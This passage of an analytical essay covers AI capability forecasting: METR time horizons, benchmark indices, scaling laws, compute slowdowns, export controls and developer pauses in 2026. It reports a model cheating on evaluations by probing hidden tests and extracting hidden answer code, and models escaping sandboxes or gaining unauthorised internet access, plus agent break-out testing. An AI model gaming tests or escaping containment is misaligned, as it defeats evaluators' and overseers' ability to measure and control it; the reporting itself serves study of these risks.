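A forecaster can't choose between the rows from the calculation alone. The long series covers more kinds of model, but its earliest models could do only very short tasks. The short series has few models, all from a period in which developers turned to reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers. If that change caused the faster growth, the growth may slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training budgets. A forecaster who chooses 89 days is therefore partly making an assumption about how developers will spend their money.

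The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. On the 131-day trend, the low end gives a date of January 2028 and the high end April 2027, nine months apart. The choice of doubling time in the table shifts the date about twice as much.

METR's researchers found a lot of noise in the human times, and estimate that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this sort of uncertainty included. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of 131 days. The doubling times are more stable because an error that makes every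 task look twice as long raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

This reassurance depends on the error being similar for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope. The data are also weakest for long tasks. In the January version, METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

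In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalized steep curves more than METR intended. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it would delay the dates in the table by one to two months. The horizons of earlier models changed less, so the trend should also become slightly less steep.

METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented results for newer models on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, a working month is about two doublings away. Counting from Astra's launch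 on September 3, models would reach that horizon in April 2027, between the two earlier dates in the table. The new estimate comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't strictly continue the old trend line.

The meaning of a month-long horizon is less clear. In a January post about the measure's limits, METR (2026) notes that all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work together. None of METR's tasks has a model work with a person over several rounds, so the results can't show whether a model with a very long horizon would need the supervision that an employee gets. The same post mentions an argument that the trend must eventually curve upward, because an AI that could do everything people do would have no limit on task length. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing the single parameter that controls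 this curve can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### Many benchmarks in one score

METR's horizon mostly describes software work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tries to cover more with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. A simple average of the scores wouldn't work because no model has been tested on every benchmark, and an easy benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near 100%.

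Epoch instead uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so Epoch can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

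Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 120 and 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 88% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 154 should score 97% and 60%. The same improvement adds 9 percentage points on one and 33 on the other, so a forecaster who watched only the easier benchmark might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

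METR estimates a task's difficulty from how long people take to do it, while Epoch estimates it from how models perform. This makes Epoch's index easier to extend to new subjects, but its scores have no meaning outside the index. If a forecast puts the best model at 170, someone still has to work out which benchmarks a model with that score should pass to know what it can do.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press account of a report by OpenAI, gives two recent growth rates. According to Epoch, the best models have improved by 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two rates cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so the higher one is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

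Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about how fast AI improves need a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. He thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. If he is right, a rise from 140 to 154 on a capability index and a rise from 154 to 168 may not be equal improvements in capability, even though both are 14 points. His argument seems correct, but it weakens claims about acceleration more than it weakens forecasts. We can check a forecast of the score on a named test on a named date without knowing whether the points are equal.

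### Whether general capability is one quantity

The index is useful only if models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others, and an analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham suggests that they do. He applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The most important combination looks like general capability, since scores tend to rise together even across subjects. He called the second "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Models with a lot of it are good at tasks that require many steps with tools, but weaker at images and mathematics.

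Benchmark scores can rise together without measuring one underlying ability. Among children of different ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow up. Newer models use more computing power and data, and their developers try to improve many skills at once, so benchmark scores would correlate even if the skills were separate. This may not matter for a short forecast, as long as developers keep improving everything together. But if they moved most of their effort to programming, the correlation could weaken, and a general index would become a poor guide to the skills they had neglected.

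Other evidence shows large differences between skills. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, computer use would be about two years or more behind software if both improved at the same rate, though their rates could differ.

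Tests based on human psychology show a similar pattern. Sarma and colleagues cite work by Dan Hendrycks and others, who adapted tests of ten human mental abilities for AI. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in basic abilities such as long-term memory. Someone who needs a model to remember last month's work could not see these weaknesses from the overall score alone.

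AI abilities are uneven even within one profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in research work, the company's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's employees chose which tasks to give the agents and may have handed over harder ones as the agents improved, so the numbers are better evidence of unevenness than of a trend.

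METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but unlike most of METR's earlier ones, they are hard for a program to check and hard for developers to train models on.

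General capability seems real enough to forecast average performance, but not performance on a particular task. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, proposed a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as vision in the middle, and single tasks at the bottom. He also warned that one system's skill with language and another's skill at perception don't show that anyone can combine them in one system. A forecaster could use the hierarchy to estimate when software will match accountants on a fixed set of tax returns. She would test current models on tax returns, estimate how far they are behind the general trend, and only then use the trend's slope.

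### From computing power to capability

The alternative to extending test results is to project what developers put into their models. This requires a link between inputs and results, and scaling laws provide part of it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Larger N and D reduce the last two terms, but the loss can't fall below 1.69, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

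DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes 100 times the compute and reduces the loss to about 1.81. The formula helps a developer decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data. It doesn't predict whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can prepare a tax return, so a capability forecaster still has to connect the loss to a test score, usually by looking at how earlier models did.

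Even the first half is less exact than its decimal places make it look. In 2024 the future founders of Mechanize and a colleague refitted the DeepMind data and got noticeably different constants. Methods also change, and Brundage cites a 2013 estimate that, in several areas of computing, gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from faster hardware. He adds that projecting the two separately may be misleading, because faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms.

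Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, has four parts and skips the step from loss to test scores. It estimates when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Although this definition refers to an effect on society, the model forecasts when the training run would become affordable, so it is mostly about capability.

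1. *The compute requirement.* Nobody knows how much compute such a model would need, so Cotra used several biological comparisons as anchors and gave each a weight. At the low end is the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. At the high end is all the computation that animal brains did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Most of the weight went to estimates in between, for artificial networks that do about as much computation per second as a brain.
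2. *Better methods.* The requirement falls over time as algorithmic efficiency rises.
3. *Cheaper hardware.* Each dollar buys more operations every year.
4. *Spending.* Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025, and that the amount would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP.

The last two parts give how much compute a developer can afford in each year. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the combined weight of all the estimates at or below that year's amount.

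A simplified example shows how much the timeline depends on spending. Suppose the requirement is a million times what a developer can afford now, or about 20 doublings. If spending doubles every two years, and hardware and methods each double in efficiency every two and a half years, the gap shrinks by 1.3 doublings a year and closes in about 15 years. If spending stays flat, it closes in 25 years.

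Cotra's original median was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues write that compute and algorithmic efficiency have both since grown faster than she assumed, and that updating such models with newer trends gives central estimates around 2030. The anchors remain doubtful, because it's unclear why the amount of computation in evolution should have much to do with training a language model. But Cotra's model has an advantage over METR's straight line. Both depend on how much developers spend, but readers can see that assumption and lower it only in Cotra's model.

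A projection based only on compute can also miss a change in how fast models improve. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It attributed most of the change to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty.

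### The same model under different conditions

Both methods need a measurement of what current models can do, and that measurement depends on how someone uses the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with Provider Adapter, a harness that rival developers can't use. If a forecasting question had asked when a model would first reach 90%, Astra would have settled it only if Provider Adapter results counted.

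The score from the standard harness is better for comparing developers, because it runs all their models with the same software. The score from a harness adapted to the model is better for estimating what the model can do in a product with similarly adapted software. Developers have commercial reasons to improve this software, so part of an apparent trend in model capability may come from better software around the models.

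The software used to run the tests can also affect a model's measured horizon. When METR switched to different software, it ran five models on its old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so some of this is chance, but METR found that GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, did significantly better on the old system.

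Scoring rules can make an even larger difference. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to score its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust.

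The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or more than 13 months even on the 89-day trend. The right rule for counting cheating depends on what the forecast is for. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, since a program that only passes the tests is no use to it. Someone worried about cyberattacks has a reason to count it as a capability, because attackers also find and exploit weaknesses. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even a fixed rule can give different results when the instructions change.

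In 2015, Brundage suggested speaking of "states of the art" in the plural, because performance depends on the hardware, the data and the amount of human help. An ordinary office may therefore reach a given level of performance later than the date forecast for a laboratory's best setup.

### Signs that a projection is failing

A trend can stop being a good basis for a forecast before anyone sees it bend. Several signs are visible in the data itself.

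- The best models run out of hard tasks. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours" in May 2026 and warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything longer. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more. A lower limit like this can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down.
- A new set of tasks changes the history. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. A forecaster should compare doubling times only if someone has tested old and new models on the same tasks.
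- The rate depends on where the line begins. Besides the three doubling times in METR's table, the estimate for Anthropic has this problem, because METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Any later period would then look fast by comparison.
- A handful of tasks decides the result. Without the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems at which the model was unusually good.
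- Tests and daily work move apart. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks OpenAI's agents complete inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extended benchmark trends predict. Some of the difference may reflect which tasks the staff assigned, but it would be a mistake to dismiss it for that reason if the forecast is about useful work.

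These signs give little reason to move the forecast date earlier or later. A saturated test can hide either rapid progress or a slowdown, so forecasters should usually widen their range of dates. METR has also changed what it tests. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five selected tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Forecasters may learn more about one difficult activity from such results, but they can't project a trend until several generations of models have attempted the same task.

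## Decisions that speed up or slow down capability

Anyone who projects AI capability from computing power has to assume how fast developers will add chips and improve their methods. Developers, investors and governments all influence those rates, so a simple way to test the claim that capability follows a fixed path is to change one of the rates and see how far the forecast date moves.

### How slower compute growth delays a milestone

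Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3), so a thousandfold gain takes about 2.6 years (ln 1,000 / ln 15). If developers slow their purchases so that training compute only doubles each year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the same gain takes about 3.9 years, or 1.3 years longer.

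This calculation assumes that methods keep improving as fast as before. They would probably improve more slowly, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer of the experiments that lead to better methods.

In an extreme case, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth. On a logarithmic scale, doubling every year is 43% as fast as growing fivefold (ln 2 / ln 5), so algorithmic efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute grows only 3.2-fold. The thousandfold gain then takes 5.9 years, a delay of 3.4 years instead of 1.3. The actual delay is presumably between these two figures, depending on how well researchers can make up for missing experiments by choosing the remaining ones more carefully.

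### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, base a forecast on the extreme case. Their model has two equations. In the first,

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be almost any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

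dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments, λ is how much extra progress more experiments bring, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so A must grow at λ/β times the rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress gets close to this rate within months, as long as compute is growing quickly. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, and that F is a power law, meaning that a tenfold increase in effective compute always multiplies the horizon by the same number. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so if research compute grows half as fast,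 the horizon does too.

Between 2018 and 2025, the time horizons of OpenAI's models and the company's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the ratio of two constant growth rates is always constant, whether or not one quantity causes the other to grow. The data from those years also don't show what happens to time horizons when compute growth slows.

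The researchers therefore also compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so only the compute differs much. Under the researchers' statistical model, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. Across 30 data points, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% after a correction for how well the developers had balanced model size against training data. The slope was about 0.45, so with fixed methods it takes about 4.6 times the compute to double the horizon.

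This test also has weaknesses, and the researchers don't consider its result decisive. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR usually does. The line also leveled off somewhat for the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, reported by The Information in September 2025, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterward. Models then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend predicts. Harder milestones are delayed more because models reach the easier ones before the slowdown begins. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the leveling off may suggest, the delays are longer, and models reach a one-week horizon at 50%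 success seven years late instead of two.

These dates already look too late. At the growth rates measured in 2026, models could reach a one-month horizon in 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute. The recent speed-up at Anthropic, which METR did not attribute to faster compute growth, casts doubt on this assumption. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%. But they assume OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and the supply of AI systems that do research could grow much faster.

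*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, expects a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow the growth of horizons "somewhat" and developers partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. The disagreement is over how much developers can improve their methods by spending more money without also buying chips for experiments. On either view, a lasting change in compute growth changes when a capability arrives, which contradicts the fixed-path claim.

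Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks. By the same arithmetic, adding one year to the 2.6-year wait in the example above would require deliberately slowing the growth of effective compute from 15-fold a year to about sevenfold. Adding two years would require slowing it to about 4.6-fold.

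### Export controls and the four-month lag

Governments have already limited some developers' compute. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. In March 2023 NVIDIA introduced the H800 for Chinese customers, a version of its leading chip with slower connections to other chips, but the United States restricted the H800 too that October. The US government has tightened and loosened the controls since then.

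The best-known result under the controls is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the company's technical report, it trained the model on 2,048 H800s for about two months, and on its own benchmarks the model came close to the leading US models of the time. DeepSeek reduced the harm from slow connections by having the chips exchange data while they were still calculating. Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally for about seven months, and the training figure leaves out earlier experiments. Both facts weaken some commentators' claim that the model proved the controls had failed. The case shows that a skilled team can do a lot with somewhat worse chips, but it is weak evidence of what the team could do with far fewer of them.

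Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best models overall by about four months. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this lag is not the same as China's. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

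Either number is good evidence that the controls, as the United States has enforced them, haven't kept a general level of capability out of Chinese developers' reach for long. But the numbers can't show how far behind those developers would be without controls, because nobody has observed that situation. They might be level with US companies, ahead of them, or just as far behind for other reasons.

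One difficulty is that followers learn from leaders. They read the leaders' papers, copy their products, and train their own models on answers from the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder. This is a guess, but if he's right, part of the lag comes from limited access to US models rather than to chips. Followers would also slow down when leaders do, so we couldn't use the current lag to predict how quickly a Chinese developer would take over if US companies stopped.

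A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leaders are progressing. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the leader has about 2.5 times as much as a developer four months behind. If growth slowed to sixfold a year, the same 2.5-fold gap would be a six-month lag. The lag can therefore lengthen without the controls becoming more effective, and a widening gap in compute can go unnoticed when progress is fast.

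Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants limits on China's remote access to data centers as well as controls on chip exports. Without limits on remote access, a Chinese developer may be able to rent abroad the chips it can't import.

How much export controls matter to a forecast depends on whose capability it covers. Controls on developers behind the leaders may hardly affect the date when the first developer passes a test. They matter much more for the date when a Chinese developer passes it, or when anyone can download a model that does. They also affect how much the leaders think they can slow down.

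### What developers stopped in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases that Anthropic, Meta and Google reported over the following weeks, mostly from tests of their models' hacking skills. Developers then held back in several ways. News reports often called these measures pauses, although they affected different stages of development.

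| Decision | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, but its largest planned run waited until August 28 |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
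| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end reported by November 30 |
| OpenAI, September | General access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features | At least nine weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Heath (2026) reported the August pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed system meant to contain it. The lengths in the first row come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic described its own measure in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). "Environments" here means the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks.

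OpenAI paused frontier training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the pause also covered internal inference, meaning the company's own use of its frontier models. The pause could therefore slow capability both by stopping training and by taking a tool away from the researchers.

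Pausing training is the most direct way to change the capability path, but these pauses were short compared with the uncertainty in the trend. If horizons double every 131 days, 11 days without progress leave the best model's horizon about 6% shorter than it would have been, and six weeks leave it 20% shorter. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half its estimate to more than double. Measurements that imprecise can't reveal either pause, so a straight trend for 2026 wouldn't be evidence that the pauses had no effect.

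KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns. The model was already built, so halting its release changed deployment but not capability, and a developer can keep training a model it withholds. Withholding a model can still mislead forecasters, because METR plots time horizons against release dates. If a developer holds back its best model, the published trend appears to slow even though the company's progress hasn't. A forecasting question that counts only public models would also resolve later.

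Restrictions on access have even less effect on capability. On September 3, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced a public version of the model, which refuses advanced cyber requests. According to a headline on the page of Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, with a cybersecurity rating of "critical", on November 6. If approved customers can now get the missing features through GPT-6 Cyber, they waited about nine weeks. The restriction may continue for everyone else. In both cases the underlying model already had the capability, and OpenAI limited only who could use it.

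In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment, which means how well its behavior matches what people intend, and to protect its parameters from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company could extend it in January. The decision is easy to mistake for one about deployment, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) both describe it in terms of the model's release. The release will come six weeks late only if the later stages take as long as Anthropic had planned.

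Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* goes further, saying that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. But it also says that Anthropic has continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its best ones. Amodei did write of "costly delays" in launching models both commercially and inside the company, so release was probably delayed somewhat as well.

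A delay in pretraining may also be shorter than it seems. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. The company's staffing changes are harder to explain that way. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. Those people would otherwise have spent most weeks of the year improving capability, whatever stage the next model had reached.

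### Whether competition fixes the pace

The mechanism Dafoe proposed predicts that competition sets the pace of AI where rivalry is strong. If so, no developer could slow down alone without falling behind. Anthropic provided some evidence for this in February 2026, when its rivals were close. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

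The calls for a slowdown in the autumn can also be read as a sign that developers expect to lose ground commercially if they slow down alone, since otherwise they would have little reason to ask their rivals to join them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei links his plan to "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter, and writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. At a staff meeting, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause together with rival developers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) describe the company's position more bluntly in their title, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

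But if the leading companies prefer a slower pace and keep racing only because they distrust one another, an agreement or a law could change the pace quickly. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The letter and the essays are evidence that competition constrains each company separately. They are weaker evidence that the pace would be different under other rules, because people can state a preference without acting on it.

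Anthropic's delay in November is stronger evidence that competition leaves developers some room to slow down, because the company acted alone. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also paused alone in September, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. These decisions are compatible with the February policy if a developer will accept a delay of weeks as long as it keeps its place in the race. RogerDearnaley points out that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic would, so Anthropic may have expected to fall behind by very little.

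The delay didn't obviously hurt Anthropic's share price. Nolan reports that the shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company's record stock market debut. This is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, since they read the whole essay at once. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day, because Amodei had also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Anthropic's shareholders may have been reacting to that part of the essay.

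Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that Anthropic helps create the competition it cites. Amodei hopes other companies will copy his company's safety practices, and thinks this works best if Anthropic leads. Mowshowitz answers that racing for the lead also pushes others to race. If he is right, the intensity of competition depends partly on companies' choices, and a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a constant.

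None of the leading companies has tried a long pause. Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks that the worry about China is manageable and that the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when measured by China's ability to keep advancing the frontier by itself. The restraints of 2026 lasted only weeks, so they can't settle a disagreement about what would happen over years.

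### Delays that shrink and delays that grow

A forecaster needs to know how a decision will affect milestone dates after it is no longer in force. A single interruption delays later milestones by about its own length at most, and often by less. A lower growth rate delays distant milestones more than near ones. If effective compute grows 10% more slowly on a logarithmic scale, the thousandfold gain in the earlier example comes 15 weeks late, and a millionfold gain comes 30 weeks late.

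Interruptions often delay progress by less than their own length because developers catch up. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and that Amodei expects this to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The growth rates used above allow a rough estimate. If methods keep improving threefold a year, they account for about 41% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. A training run that starts six weeks late with the originally planned number of chips would therefore be about three and a half weeks behind the trend.

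If the developer also adds the chips that arrive during those six weeks, the delayed model can be as good as the trend predicts for its later date. The developer still loses six weeks in which it could have sold an earlier model or used it for research. But a plot of the best models over time might show only a longer interval followed by a bigger step.

How much developers can catch up after an interruption depends on what they keep accumulating during it. Suppose a law freezes the size of training runs for a year while developers continue to buy chips and run small experiments. When the freeze ends, they can train a much larger model almost at once and recover most of the lost year. If investors cancel data centers during the freeze, or falling sales leave less money for chips, developers can recover much less. The researchers whom Anthropic has moved to safety work also can't regain the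 time they would have spent on capability research, although someone else may do that research later.

Other developers can also shorten a delay. If the leader is four weeks ahead and stops for six, a rival reaches the leader's next planned step only four weeks later than the leader would have. One company's delay can't hold back the frontier for longer than its lead, provided that its rivals don't slow down too or depend on its work. If every US company stopped for two years, the same reasoning would limit the delay to the 6 to 12 months by which Chinese models trail. That limit is less certain, because developers who learn from the leaders might find it harder to advance without them.

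Anthropic is also trying a rule that could affect the growth rate. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that improves the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants a law that would set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. Each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because research continues with older models, but the delay recurs with every generation.

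Suppose, with invented numbers, that building the next model takes 240 days with the old model's help and 180 days with the new one's. Waiting 14 days before using the new model would add 3.5 days to the 180, and waiting 90 days would add about 22. If the new model instead made research twice as fast as the old one, cutting the total to 120 days, a 90-day wait would add 45. The rule therefore slows development more as AI becomes more useful in AI research, which is when Amodei thinks a speed limit matters most. Diario TI reports that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so a forecaster shouldn't yet include the 14-day wait in a long-term trend.

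Some decisions may change what kind of AI developers build as well as when they build it. Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses major algorithmic advances for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training. If the company rejects an efficient method because nobody can monitor the resulting model, more chips won't necessarily lead it to the AI it would have built with that method. Whether the whole field changes direction depends on whether rivals also reject the method.

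The proposals of late November would make capability depend on progress in safety. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model above a threshold until its safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Yicai, these limits would rise as safety techniques matured.

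Under such a rule, a forecaster would need to estimate when developers could build each capability and when regulators would accept the evidence of its safety, then forecast the later date. If developers could pass a threshold in 2028 and the evidence was ready in 2027, the rule would cause no delay. If the evidence wasn't ready until 2030, the rule would delay the capability by two years, and faster progress in chips or algorithms wouldn't bring it forward.

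## Forecasting deployment and its economic effect

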